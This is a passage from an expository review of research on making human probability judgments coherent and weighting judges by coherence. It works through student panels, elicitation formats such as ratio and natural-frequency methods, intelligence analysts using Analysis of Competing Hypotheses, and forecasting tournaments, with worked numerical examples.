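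Collins and colleagues point out that other popular methods need a similar number of answers. Some ask each judge for a range around the estimate, and others ask judges to predict the rest of the panel's answers.

The comparison with a simple average of the same judges leaves out the option of asking three times as many people one question each, instead of asking each person three. Whether that is better depends on the size of the panel. If each judge's answer has a random error of typically 20 points, and the whole panel shares a bias of 10 points, the expected squared error of the average is 10² + 20²/n, where n is the number of judges. Tripling a panel of 10 lowers this error from 140 to 113, a fall of 19%, while tripling a panel of 100 lowers it only from 104 to 101. Recruiting more judges is therefore a reasonable alternative to asking more questions when the panel is small, but it gains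 little when the panel is large.

### Two gains, and the choice of β

The 30% improvement in the 2013 study combines the gains from two steps, making each student's answers coherent and weighting the students. The theorem guarantees that the first step lowers the total squared error of a student's related answers, so only the gain from the second is evidence that coherent students know more. Mandel and colleagues describe a gain from coherentizing and a further gain from weighting. When Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data years later, they corrected every student's answers first and then compared weighted with unweighted averages, so that any difference came from the weights.

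The two gains can differ in size, as the marble bag example shows. The table gives the mean squared distance between the panel's two probabilities and the correct 70% and 30%.

| Panel of Ruth, Omar, Inge and Paul | Red | Blue | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stated answers | 48.0% | 59.5% | .0677 |
| Average of the corrected answers | 44.25% | 55.75% | .0663 |
| Corrected and weighted, β = 10 | 49.4% | 50.6% | .0426 |

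Coherentizing lowers the error by 2%, and weighting lowers the remainder by 36%. Reporting only the combined fall of 37% would hide that nearly all of it depends on an assumption the theorem doesn't support. The assumption holds well enough here because the main effect of the weighting is to give little weight to Paul, who is both the least coherent and the least accurate judge.

No theory determines β. A larger value helps if the most coherent judges are also the most knowledgeable, but it concentrates the weight on fewer judges, which loses some of the benefit of averaging. The next table shows the combined chance of red for the same four judges, and for a panel without Ruth.

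| β | All four judges | Omar, Inge and Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% | 35.7% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 38.3% |
| 100 | 45.4% | 21.4% |

In both panels, β = 10 gives a result closer to the correct 70% than equal weights do. With β = 100, the larger panel's result is barely better than with equal weights, and the smaller panel's is far worse. Nearly all the weight in the smaller panel goes to Omar, who is coherent but badly wrong. A user cannot tell from the judges' numbers alone which situation applies.

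A researcher can find out which β works best only by trying several values on questions with known answers. The value that does best on those questions will usually do somewhat worse on new ones, because it partly fits chance features of the data used to choose it. The same problem arises when choosing among several rules and several ways of measuring incoherence, as the 2013 study did. "Up to 30%" is the largest improvement Karvetski and colleagues found, so an organizer who adopts the method should expect less. A fairer test would choose β and the rule on half of the topics and measure the gain on the other half or, better, on different people.

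The almost 14,000 ratings came from only 58 psychology undergraduates, 30 in one experiment and 28 in the other. With so few students, one or two who were unusually well-informed and consistent could account for much of the gain from weighting. The comparison between spaced and grouped statements has the same weakness, because different students took part in each.

The studies also could not establish why weighting worked. One possibility is that coherence is a by-product of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will probably answer close to 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent without any effort to make it so. Another possibility is carelessness. A student who hurries or misreads "not" will tend to be both incoherent and inaccurate on that topic, so weighting by coherence would give careless answers less influence. A third possibility is skill with numbers,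 which would help on every topic.

If coherence comes from knowing a particular fact, a student's consistency about the moon landings is no reason to trust the same student about chemistry. If it comes from general care or skill, an organizer could score judges once, on any convenient set of questions, and use those weights for all other questions. Olson and Karvetski scored each judgment on its own set of related answers, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

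## 2005 to 2019: asking questions so that incoherence does not arise

An organizer can also ask questions in a way that makes contradictions difficult or impossible. Psychologists tested several such designs between 2005 and 2019, and most made the answers more coherent. It is harder to establish whether the answers also became more accurate. A judge may give coherent answers only because the question allowed no others.

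### Fixing the total

The simplest design shows the judge every member of a partition and accepts only answers that total 100%. For an event and its opposite, a slider also keeps the total at 100%. A judge who moves it to 60% for rain also sets the probability of no rain to 40%.

A milder design puts related questions side by side and lets the judge notice the connection. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, asked trainee analysts for the probabilities of two opposites, back to back, on eight problems. Before receiving any instruction, more than half of the analysts gave pairs of answers that added up to 100% every time. Mandel thought that asking the two questions back to back had helped, since people in earlier experiments were less consistent when other questions came in between.

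A slider collects only one estimate, so it loses the accuracy gained by combining two. If a judge's errors on rain and on no rain are independent and typically 10 points, coherentizing the two answers cuts the typical error to 7.1 points, while the error with a slider stays at 10. The side-by-side design has the same drawback when a judge writes "60%" for rain and then works out "40%" for no rain from it. To get two estimates, the organizer has to separate the questions and accept some incoherence.

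A slider also doesn't show whether a judge left it at 50% out of ignorance. Mandel reports that far fewer people answered fifty-fifty in a 2005 experiment that offered "don't know" as a response, so adding that option is an easy improvement. Forcing the probabilities to total 100% also removes the incoherence score, which some researchers would rather keep as information about the judge.

### The pull towards equal shares

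The main objection to forced totals is that the answers depend on how the organizer divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities tend towards equal shares for all the listed events. They suggested that a typical judge starts by giving each event the same probability and then adjusts too little for their own knowledge.

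A simple formula shows the consequence. Suppose a judge moves only 70% of the way from equal shares to a considered opinion p. With n events on the list, the answer is

0.3 × (1/n) + 0.7 × p.

An engineer is asked why a pump failed. The table shows the probability he would state for a worn seal if his considered opinion were 10%, and if it were 60%.

| Number of causes on the list | Considered opinion 10% | Considered opinion 60% |
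|---|---|---|
| 2 (worn seal, anything else) | 22% | 57% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% |

The engineer's answers total 100% on every list, so his incoherence score is 0 and coherentizing changes nothing. Yet his answer for the seal varies by 12 points with the length of the list. The effect can also help by accident, as when a list has ten causes and the correct probability for one of them is exactly a tenth.

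The Stanford doctors who had to make their diagnoses total 100% behaved somewhat like this. Their averages for gastroenteritis, 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, were close to equal shares of a third and a sixth. But the pull towards equal shares cannot be the whole explanation. If it alone had caused the drop, equal shares would have made up nine-tenths of each answer, and "none of the above" could not have exceeded 40% on the short list, but it averaged 50%. The doctors also seem to have neglected the unnamed diagnoses, as support theory predicts.

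A question's wording can set the starting point even without a printed list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording brings to mind two possibilities, hotter and not hotter, and suggests a probability of one half. Another invites a comparison with each of the other six days and suggests one seventh, and a slider would allow either answer.

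An organizer can detect the pull by giving two halves of a panel different lists. If the engineers given two causes average 22% for the seal and those given four average 14.5%, the 7.5-point gap equals the strength of the pull times (1/2 − 1/4), so the strength is 0.3. Solving the formula for p then recovers the 10%. This calculation assumes that the formula is right and that the engineers don't neglect the unnamed causes, so in practice it is more useful for detecting the pull than for correcting it.

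### Naming the alternative

In *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, Williams and Mandel (2007) used the term "evaluation frame" for a question that names both possibilities, such as "How likely is it to rain rather than stay dry?" They called a question that names only one, such as "How likely is it to rain tomorrow?", an "economy frame". They had noticed that studies in which the judged probabilities of opposites totalled 100% tended to use evaluation frames, while studies with totals below 100% tended to use economy frames.

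They tested this on 40 students at the University of Toronto, who played military analysts investigating an outbreak of illness. Before each question, a student saw 20 patient records, one at a time, showing whether each patient had a certain virus and whether they were ill. Half the students then judged, for example, how likely the illness was to be "present rather than absent" in a patient with the virus. The other half answered the same questions without the words "rather than absent". Because Williams and Mandel had chosen the records, they knew the correct answer to every question.

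The students' probabilities for opposite possibilities totalled 95.9% on average with the evaluation frame and 89.1% with the economy frame. The students also rated how much each type of patient record mattered. Those who saw the longer questions gave more equal weight to records for and against the possibility in question, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect of the wording on accuracy.

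The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because Williams and Mandel measured average bias, in which overestimates cancel underestimates. For an event and its opposite, that average is always half the gap between the sum of the two answers and 100%, so a more coherent group had to be less biased, as Williams and Mandel acknowledged. A student who gave 40% to an event with a 20% chance, and 60% to its opposite, would have an average bias of zero even though both answers were 20 points off.

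In effect, the longer wording raised the average answer by about 3.4 points. This helped with likely events, which the students underestimated. They already overestimated events with a 0% chance, and for chances of 0% and 20% the longer wording appeared to make their answers slightly less accurate, though the difference could have been random. Williams and Mandel suggested that the short form might suit rare events better. The answer scale may also have mattered, since its marker started at 50% and the students' answers were too close to the middle.

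### Counting cases

Natural frequencies replace percentages with counts of people, such as 80 cancers among 1,030 positive mammograms. To test whether a short lesson in this technique would help intelligence analysts, Mandel taught it to 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence.

The trainees imagined meeting a "mystery person" from a population split equally between Group A and Group B. In one problem, for instance, 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B have some attribute, such as smoking, and the person has it. What are the chances that the person belongs to A, and to B? A common mistake is to answer 60% and 20%, which confuses the chance that a member of A smokes with the chance that a smoker is a member of A. The lesson taught the trainees to draw a tree of cases instead:

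- Of 100 people, 50 belong to Group A, and 30 of them smoke.
- The other 50 belong to Group B, and 10 of them smoke.
- So 30 of the 40 smokers, or 75%, belong to A, and 25% belong to B.

The two answers split the same 40 smokers, so they must total 100%, but the mistaken answers total 80%. With rates of 98% and 58%, the same mistake gives a total of 156%. The correct answers there are 63% and 37%.

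Mandel tested the trainees on eight problems before the lesson and eight matching ones straight after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for the two groups | 91% | 99% |
| Average total where the common mistake gives less than 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Average total where the common mistake gives more than 100% | 99% | 102% |
| Trainees whose answers totalled 100% on all eight problems | 54% | 83% |
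| Trainees who always chose the group they had rated likelier | 53% | 83% |

The fourth row leaves out three trainees who had answered 50% and 50% on most problems before the lesson. No trainee did so afterwards. The lesson raised answers only where they had been too low, whereas the evaluation frame seemed to raise them everywhere. Answers also moved closer to the values that Bayes' rule gives, especially for the more likely group, where the errors had been larger.

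Mandel had no group that took both tests without the lesson, so practice may account for part of the gain. He also tested the trainees immediately, so he relied on experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer for evidence on whether the effects of such lessons last. In those experiments, people taught with counts did as well after five weeks or three months as on the day of the lesson, while people taught the formula usually forgot much of it.

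Researchers disagree about why counts help. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, contrasted the view that frequencies themselves reduce errors with the view that people need to see how one set is contained in another, whatever the format. The evidence Mandel reviewed partly supports both views. Diagrams of the sets can help without counts, but in several studies diagrams with counts worked better. Even with counts, many people still get such problems wrong. In the title of their paper in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss ask why only 24% of people can solve them in natural frequencies.

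The greater limitation is that a tree needs rates to start from. Mandel conceded that few intelligence assessments rest on numerical evidence, and that this limits the method's use in that work for now. An analyst judging whether a government will fall, for example, does not have 100 similar governments to sort into branches.

### Asking how many times likelier

In the ratio method, the judge compares the events two at a time and says which is likelier and by how many times. The organizer derives the probabilities from these answers, so the judge never states one. Han-Hui Por and David Budescu proposed and tested the method in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair‐wise Comparisons* (2016).

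Suppose a football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. A judge says that a home win is twice as likely as a draw, a draw three times as likely as an away win, and a home win four times as likely as an away win. The first two ratios imply that a home win is six times as likely as an away win, not four. The organizer puts the ratios in a grid, adds the reverse of each (if a home win is twice as likely as a draw, a draw is half as likely as a home win), and takes the geometric mean of each row, which is the cube root of the product of its three numbers.

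| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.000 | 55.8% |
| Draw | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.145 | 32.0% |
| Away win | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.437 | 12.2% |

Dividing each geometric mean by their total, 3.582, gives the probabilities. They imply ratios of 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58, where the judge said 2, 3 and 4. The judge's first two ratios multiply to 6, which is 1.5 times the third. The method spreads this discrepancy equally over the three answers, dividing the first two ratios by 1.145, the cube root of 1.5, and multiplying the third by it. This is the coherent approximation principle applied to the logarithms of the ratios, since these probabilities minimize the sum of squared differences from the judge's answers on that scale.

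If the organizer had used only two of the three ratios, the probability of a home win would have been 60%, 57% or 50%, depending on which ratio was left out. Using all three avoids having to choose which one to leave out. The main alternative to the geometric mean is the eigenvalue method, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure* examines both. The two methods always give the same result for three events, but can differ for four or more if the ratios conflict.

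Por and Budescu tested the method on joint events, such as a sunny day with a rise in the stock market. The four combinations of sun or no sun with a rise or no rise form a partition, which takes six comparisons. In one study, people gave both direct probabilities and ratios for events of this kind. In the other, they first learned how often hypothetical pairs of events occurred, which gave a correct distribution to compare their estimates with. The ratio estimates were significantly more accurate in both studies. Por (2013), in *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, had found that ratios were better than direct estimates among people who are poor with numbers, although one might expect them to find the comparisons hard.

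In principle, the ratio between the probabilities of a home win and a draw does not depend on what else is on the list, so the method might also weaken the pull towards equal shares. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, Fan developed a version for quantities such as prices or temperatures, partly because the usual ways of asking about them give answers that depend on how the organizer divides the range into intervals.

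However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and ten events need 45. A judge also cannot say that an event is impossible, because nothing is a finite number of times likelier than an event with a probability of zero.

People's ratio judgments also depend on the examples they see. *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* describes an experiment in which the largest ratio mentioned in one group's instructions was 64, and the group's typical answer for the prestige of a physician relative to a trash collector was also 64. Suppose large examples lead a judge to square every ratio. True ratios of 2, 3 and 6 become 4, 9 and 36, which are still consistent with one another. Probabilities that should be 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, and no coherence check can detect the error.

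### Direct and ratio questions compared

Ratio answers to a partition total 100% because the organizer rescales them, whereas direct answers often do not. Some of the ratio method's advantage might therefore come from the rescaling, and an organizer could get that part without asking for ratios, by coherentizing direct answers. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that combined both ways of asking with coherentizing and several kinds of coherence weighting, using both forecasts and events with known distributions.

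Coherentizing improved accuracy in every case. The theorem guarantees this for total squared error, so the weighting results are more informative. More coherent judges were also more accurate, and weighting by coherence could improve the panel's answers, but the size of the improvement depended on how the questions were asked and on the weighting formula. Overconfidence was about the same for direct and ratio questions, so we should not expect switching to ratios to fix it.

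Exponential and linear-difference weights depend on the size of each judge's incoherence score, while rank weights depend only on the judges' order. In the simplest version, the least coherent judge gets a weight of 1, the next gets 2, and so on, with tied judges each getting the average of the weights for their places. In the marble bag example, Ruth and Omar tie as the most coherent and get 3.5 each, Inge gets 2 and Paul gets 1. Combining their corrected answers with these weights gives red a 47.2% chance, compared with 44.3% with equal weights and 49.4% with exponential weights at β = 10.

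A rank weight in this form needs no tuning parameter. It also prevents one very incoherent newcomer from making everyone else's weights nearly equal, as happens with the linear-difference formula. But it treats a small difference in incoherence the same as a large one. Inge loses over two-fifths of her weight relative to Ruth because her total is 5 points too high, and she would lose just as much if it were a tenth of a point too high.

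Fan and colleagues also found that weighting judges by coherence helped more on the questions used to score coherence than on unrelated test questions. An organizer who scores judges on one convenient set of questions and applies the weights to another should therefore expect a smaller gain than one who measures coherence on the questions that matter.

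## 2018 to 2020: intelligence analysts and tournament forecasters

Students and members of the public made most of the judgments in the earlier weighting experiments. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues reported a test of whether coherentizing and weighting would also help professionals. Their judges were 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique that intelligence agencies teach to improve such judgments.

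### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst using it makes a table with the rival hypotheses as columns and the pieces of evidence as rows, and rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that does not help separate the hypotheses, and adds up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

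Only negative ratings count toward a hypothesis's total. If one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, their totals are −2 and −1. The second hypothesis ranks higher, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support the first. Mandel and colleagues criticized this rule. They also pointed out that the instructions do not define "consistent" and that the procedure does not make analysts consider how common each possibility was to begin with (its base rate).

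American agencies adopted techniques of this kind after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 law required structured techniques in US intelligence production. A 2009 government handbook described ACH as highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence.

### The four tribes

The analysts were mostly new to the job, averaging 28 years of age and 14 months of experience. Mandel and colleagues randomly divided them into two groups of 25. One group had just learned ACH and had to use it. The other learned it only after the experiment and could work however they liked.

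All the analysts read about a person detained in a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 attributes (such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing) were in each tribe, and which of these the detainee had. They gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe, then the probability that the detainee was friendly and the probability that the detainee was hostile.

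| | Acanda (hostile) | Bango (friendly) | Conda (hostile) | Dengo (friendly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Correct probability | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Dengo is the largest tribe, but the detainee is more likely to be a Conda. Four of the attributes are equally common in these two tribes, and six others cancel out in pairs. For example, the detainee speaks Zimban, as do 75% of the Conda and 25% of the Dengo, which triples the odds of Conda relative to Dengo. But the detainee has no political affiliation, which is true of 25% of the Conda and 75% of the Dengo, and this cancels that effect.

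Only clothing and skin colour remain. The detainee wears traditional clothing, like 60% of the Conda and 40% of the Dengo, and does not have fair skin, which is true of the same percentages. Each fact multiplies the odds for Conda by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 45 and end at

(30/45) × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5,

which matches the ratio of 46% to 31%, apart from rounding.

This multiplication assumes that the attributes are independent within each tribe, so that someone's clothing gives no information about their skin colour. The analysts' instructions did not specify whether they were. If the people in traditional clothing were exactly the people without fair skin, the second fact would add no information, and Conda and Dengo would be equally likely. Mandel and colleagues acknowledged that the task does not require independence, but they found no sign that the analysts had considered whether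 the attributes were related.

### Totals far above 100%

The analysts who worked in their own way gave the four tribes probabilities that totalled 154% on average, and those who used ACH gave 177%, though the difference could have been chance. In the same two groups, the probabilities of "friendly" and "hostile" totalled 98% and 95%, neither reliably different from 100%. This is the unpacking effect again, and an evaluator who had asked only whether the detainee was friendly or hostile would have found these analysts coherent on average.

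The four questions about the tribes came one after another, which usually reduces contradictions. Mandel and colleagues therefore expected more incoherence in real intelligence work, where the connections between judgments are harder to see.

The analysts' mean absolute error on the four tribes was .21 without ACH and .26 with it. This difference too could have been chance, but if we picked one analyst at random from each group, the one who used ACH would be less accurate 62% of the time. The ACH group was better at rating how useful each attribute was. Their ratings had an average correlation of .68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with .17 in the other group. Yet within the ACH group, analysts whose ratings were closer to this measure were hardly more accurate about the tribes than the rest.

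### The gain from coherentizing and averaging

Mandel and colleagues coherentized each analyst's four probabilities with the squared-distance method and then averaged the results with equal weights. The table gives the errors for all 50 analysts.

| | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | .23 |
| Each analyst coherentized | .15 |
| Coherentized, then averaged over all 50 | .09 |

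Coherentizing cut the error by 35%, and the two steps together cut it by 61%. After coherentizing, the two groups' errors differed by only .01, so the ACH group's extra error came almost entirely from its higher totals. Averaging two analysts' judgments was reliably better than relying on one analyst, and averaging three was better than averaging two, but adding a fourth or fifth brought no significant further gain.

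The theorem does not cover absolute error, but that error was likely to fall because the totals were so far above 100%. Three invented analysts show how little knowledge the improvement requires. The first ranks the tribes in roughly the right order, the second swaps Acanda and Conda, and the third writes 50% for everything.

| Answers for Acanda, Bango, Conda, Dengo | Error as stated | Error after coherentizing |
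|---|---|---|
| .2, .4, .6, .4 | .150 | .050 |
| .6, .4, .2, .4 | .280 | .235 |
| .5, .5, .5, .5 | .250 | .135 |

All three analysts improve. The third, who knows nothing, improves by 46% and ends up slightly more accurate than the real analysts' average of .15.

### Random answers and shuffled answers

To see how much of the gain came from knowledge, Mandel and colleagues applied the same procedure to random numbers between 0 and 1. The random answers had an error of .33 before coherentizing and .21 after, a fall of 36%. The analysts' error fell by almost exactly the same percentage, so the size of their improvement is not evidence that they knew anything. Four random numbers total 200% on average, and reducing their total to 100% removes a good deal of error.

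The analysts differed from the random numbers in the error that remained, .15 against .21. But they could get some of this advantage just by choosing numbers of a sensible size, since someone who avoids extreme answers will beat random numbers without knowing which tribe is most likely.

Jon Baron therefore ran a stricter test, which the paper includes. He compared each analyst's answers with the same four numbers shuffled among the tribes, which removed only the link between number and tribe. The real answers had an error of .13 and the shuffled ones .16. Only this gap of .03 reflects what the analysts knew about which tribes were more likely. The gap is statistically reliable but small, and Mandel and colleagues concluded that the answers carried very little information about the relative chances of the four tribes.

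Someone who ignored the case information and gave each tribe a 25% probability would have an error of .135, lower than the average analyst's error after coherentization. Someone who used only the tribes' shares of the population and ignored the 12 attributes would have an error of .095. The combined judgment of 50 analysts had about the same error, .09.

The 61% reduction needs the same caution. The average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, so its error approaches .135, which is 59% below .33. Mandel and colleagues noticed this similarity and concluded that most of the fall in error came from averaging out variation rather than from wisdom in the crowd.

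However, averaging the answers of more analysts put the tribes in a more accurate order, while averaging more random answers did not. The analysts must therefore have had some information in common, which averaging brought out. That information may have been only the tribes' population shares, because ranking the tribes by size gives the correct order except that it swaps Conda and Dengo.

The shuffled test used a simpler correction, dividing each answer by the total, which had a slightly lower error than the squared-distance method (.13 instead of .15). One likely reason is that division brings the answers closer together. It turns .2, .4, .6, .4 into .125, .25, .375, .25, which narrows the gap between Acanda and Conda from 40 points to 25, whereas subtraction leaves it at 40. Narrowing the gaps between an analyst's answers helps if they are mostly noise, but it could do harm with better-informed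 judges. Mandel and colleagues warned that one set of correct answers is not enough to tell which correction is better.

### Why weighting did not help

Weighting analysts by coherence added nothing to these gains. Exponential weights gave slightly less accurate averages than equal weights, and trying a wide range of values for the tuning parameter, β, did not change this. With the main setting, β = 5, an analyst whose four probabilities totalled 154% got about 26% of the weight of a coherent analyst, and one whose total was 177% got about 15%.

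Mandel and colleagues had not expected this, since weighting had worked well in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They suggested that the task explained the difference. The students in the 2013 study drew on their own knowledge, so coherent answers could indicate who knew more. The analysts all had the same information in front of them, so their knowledge varied less and weighting had less to add. Coherentizing may also have already produced most of the possible gain.

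The comparison between the two groups supports this explanation. Analysts who used ACH tended to give probabilities with higher totals, which reduced their weights, but after coherentization their answers were about as accurate as the other group's. To that extent, the weights penalized analysts for using a technique their instructors had taught them.

Unequal weights also waste some of the benefit of averaging. If judges are equally good and their errors are independent, a weighted panel reduces random error as much as an equally weighted panel of size

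(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Ten analysts, five with a weight of 1 and five with a weight of .15, count as only about six and a half equally weighted analysts. The weights have to favor better judges reliably enough to make up for this loss.

### Before and after using a technique

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a method based on a factorized form of Bayes' theorem, which splits the calculation into separate factors, as in the comparison of Conda and Dengo. People acting as analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses, exactly one of which was true. Those who used ACH gave their judgments both before and after applying it. Neither technique improved accuracy, and ACH made the probabilities less coherent. Coherentizing and averaging the judgments, which the researchers tried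 in many versions, produced large gains in accuracy.

They also tested how people handle redundant evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a phone record favours one of them by three to one, raising its probability to 75%. A billing record of the same call adds no information, so the probability should stay at 75%. An analyst who treats the records as independent multiplies three by three, gets odds of nine to one, and answers 90%. People using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent. When the researchers made the redundancy more obvious, this tendency grew stronger.

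Karvetski and Mandel (2020) reported a further result of this experiment in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. The averaged judgments were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the gap grew with the size of the group. We should expect this if a technique leads everyone into the same mistake, because averaging reduces individual errors but not shared ones. If each person's random error is typically 20 points and the shared error rises from 5 points to 10, one person's typical error rises only from 20.6 to 22.4 points, but that of a panel of 25 rises from 6.4 to 10.8.

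Defenders of ACH could object that real evidence does not come as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants with different reliability codes. The researchers could not score accuracy because this evidence has no single correct interpretation. They asked the participants what probability they attached to each word and code, applied Bayes' rule to those probabilities, and compared the results with the participants' own answers.

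ACH did not improve coherence on any of several tests. Whether or not they used it, participants gave the two explanations probabilities that totalled more than 100%, judged equivalent cases differently, and revised their probabilities too little in response to evidence. By contrast, the British analysts' probabilities for two possibilities had totalled close to 100%. Asking about only two possibilities evidently does not ensure coherence when the evidence is vague.

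The layout of the ACH table may be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports an experiment in which the reverse layout, with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, appeared to work better. This fits Mandel and colleagues' suggestion that ACH leads people to think about one piece of evidence at a time, when they need to combine all the evidence for one hypothesis.

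### Forecasting tournaments

The researchers could calculate the correct answer to the analysts' task, but forecasts of world events can't be scored until the outcomes are known. From 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a large forecasting tournament through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. According to a participant's post, *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, several research groups each ran their own experiments on predicting world events, using separate groups of volunteers.

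One of these groups, the Good Judgment Project, had about 2,000 forecasters estimate the chances of dozens of events. According to AcaWiki's *The Good Judgment Project*, its methods of combining forecasts included giving more weight to certain kinds of forecaster and to recent forecasts, and moving the results away from 50%. This last adjustment corrects for excessive caution and, unlike coherentizing, works on a single question.

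The two corrections can also conflict. If an organizer moves forecasts away from 50% by squaring the odds, a 70% forecast becomes 84.5% and the 30% forecast for the opposite becomes 15.5%, so the pair still totals 100%. But forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% for three possibilities become 50%, 15.5% and 5.9%, which total 71%. The organizer then has to make the forecasts coherent again.

Researchers at George Mason University had worked out the kind of linked questions a tournament would need. The sets of four statements in the 2013 study are easy to adapt to forecasts: a candidate will win, the candidate will not win, a rival will win, and one of the two will win. Olson and Karvetski, also at George Mason, found that two extra questions were enough. But the 2013 study used settled facts, so a tournament organizer cannot infer from its gains how much coherentizing would improve forecasts of world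 events.

Organizers have good reasons to leave out linked questions. Asking for the chance that an event will not happen takes up a forecaster's time and adds no new outcome to score. A forecaster who gives 70% to the event and 30% to its opposite gets the same Brier score on both, so the second question adds nothing to the ranking. Tournament forecasters also have an incentive to remove their own contradictions, because an incoherent set of answers is certain to score worse than some coherent set. If they notice the connection and correct their answers, the organizer has less to repair.

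Another difficulty arises when people revise their forecasts over several months. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 30% chance of leaving office by June and a 35% chance of leaving by December. After a scandal, she raises the June figure to 60% and forgets the other question. Her forecasts are now incoherent, since anyone who leaves by June has also left by December. The nearest coherent set puts both at 47.5%, which undoes much of a well-founded revision. Giving the new forecast four times the weight of the old one puts both at 55%, but it is better to ask her about December again. Her forecasts are incoherent because one is out of date, which is little evidence of how much she knows.

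Mellers and colleagues avoided these complications by giving tournament forecasters separate coherence tests. The most accurate group, the superforecasters, did better on these tests than others.

### Use by intelligence agencies

In 2018, Mandel and colleagues wrote that intelligence organizations rarely used statistical methods to correct or combine analysts' judgments. An analyst's draft report commonly goes to colleagues who know the subject and then to the analyst's director. This review produces one revised judgment, but averaging requires several independent ones.

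They gave two examples of what agencies could do instead, neither of which involves coherentizing. Mandel and Alan Barnes had found that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. The US intelligence community had also set up a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on questions similar to those in their normal work. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. Mandel (2019) urged some scepticism about that claim and about whether any advantage came from the wisdom of the crowd, although he had recommended that the agencies look at recalibration and aggregation.

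The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) deals with the different problem of telling readers how much doubt remains in an assessment. It describes two frameworks for doing so, one of which is the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of terms for expressing probability. Neither this guidance nor the experiments on analysts are evidence that any agency coherentizes its analysts' probabilities in routine work.

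An agency that wanted to do this would first need judgments in a suitable form. Mandel and colleagues note that the hypotheses in real cases are often vague and may not form a partition. If an analyst lists three explanations and leaves out a fourth, probabilities totalling 70% may be reasonable, and forcing the total up to 100% would add 10 points to each for no reason.

Verbal probabilities also allow only a rough check of coherence. Suppose "likely" means 55% to 75% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. An analyst who calls each of two rival hypotheses likely has contradicted himself, because even the lowest readings total 110%. But if he calls one likely and the other unlikely, and one of them must be true, the total could be anywhere from 80% to 110%, and only 100% is coherent. The agency would have to ask him for numbers before it could correct his judgments.

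## 2023: two reasons why coherence weighting can work

Coherence weighting had reduced the error of student panels by up to 30%, but it had not reduced the error of the British intelligence analysts. In 2023 Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data of two earlier studies to find out when and why weighting helps. They concluded that it can work for two different reasons. An organizer who confuses them may ask questions in a way that removes the benefit.

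### Students and turtles

The first data set came from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, in which 58 students rated the probability of statements about 60 topics, such as the first person on the moon. Collins and colleagues scored each student's coherence by the additivity rule alone. For example, the probability that the first person was Armstrong plus the probability that it was Aldrin must equal the probability that it was either of them.

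The second came from 2,858 online workers in four experiments on how people decide what information to look for, reported by Wu, Meder and colleagues (2017) in *Asking better questions*. Wu (2015) describes the design of the experiments in *When the Medium Is the Message*. The workers read about an island with two species of turtle, Bayosians and Freqosians, which look identical but differ in their genes. One gene has the forms D and E, and another has L and M. The first experiment in Wu's thesis used the following figures.

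| | Bayosian | Freqosian |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the turtles | 50% | 50% |
| Have the E form | 90% | 20% |
| Have the L form | 10% | 30% |

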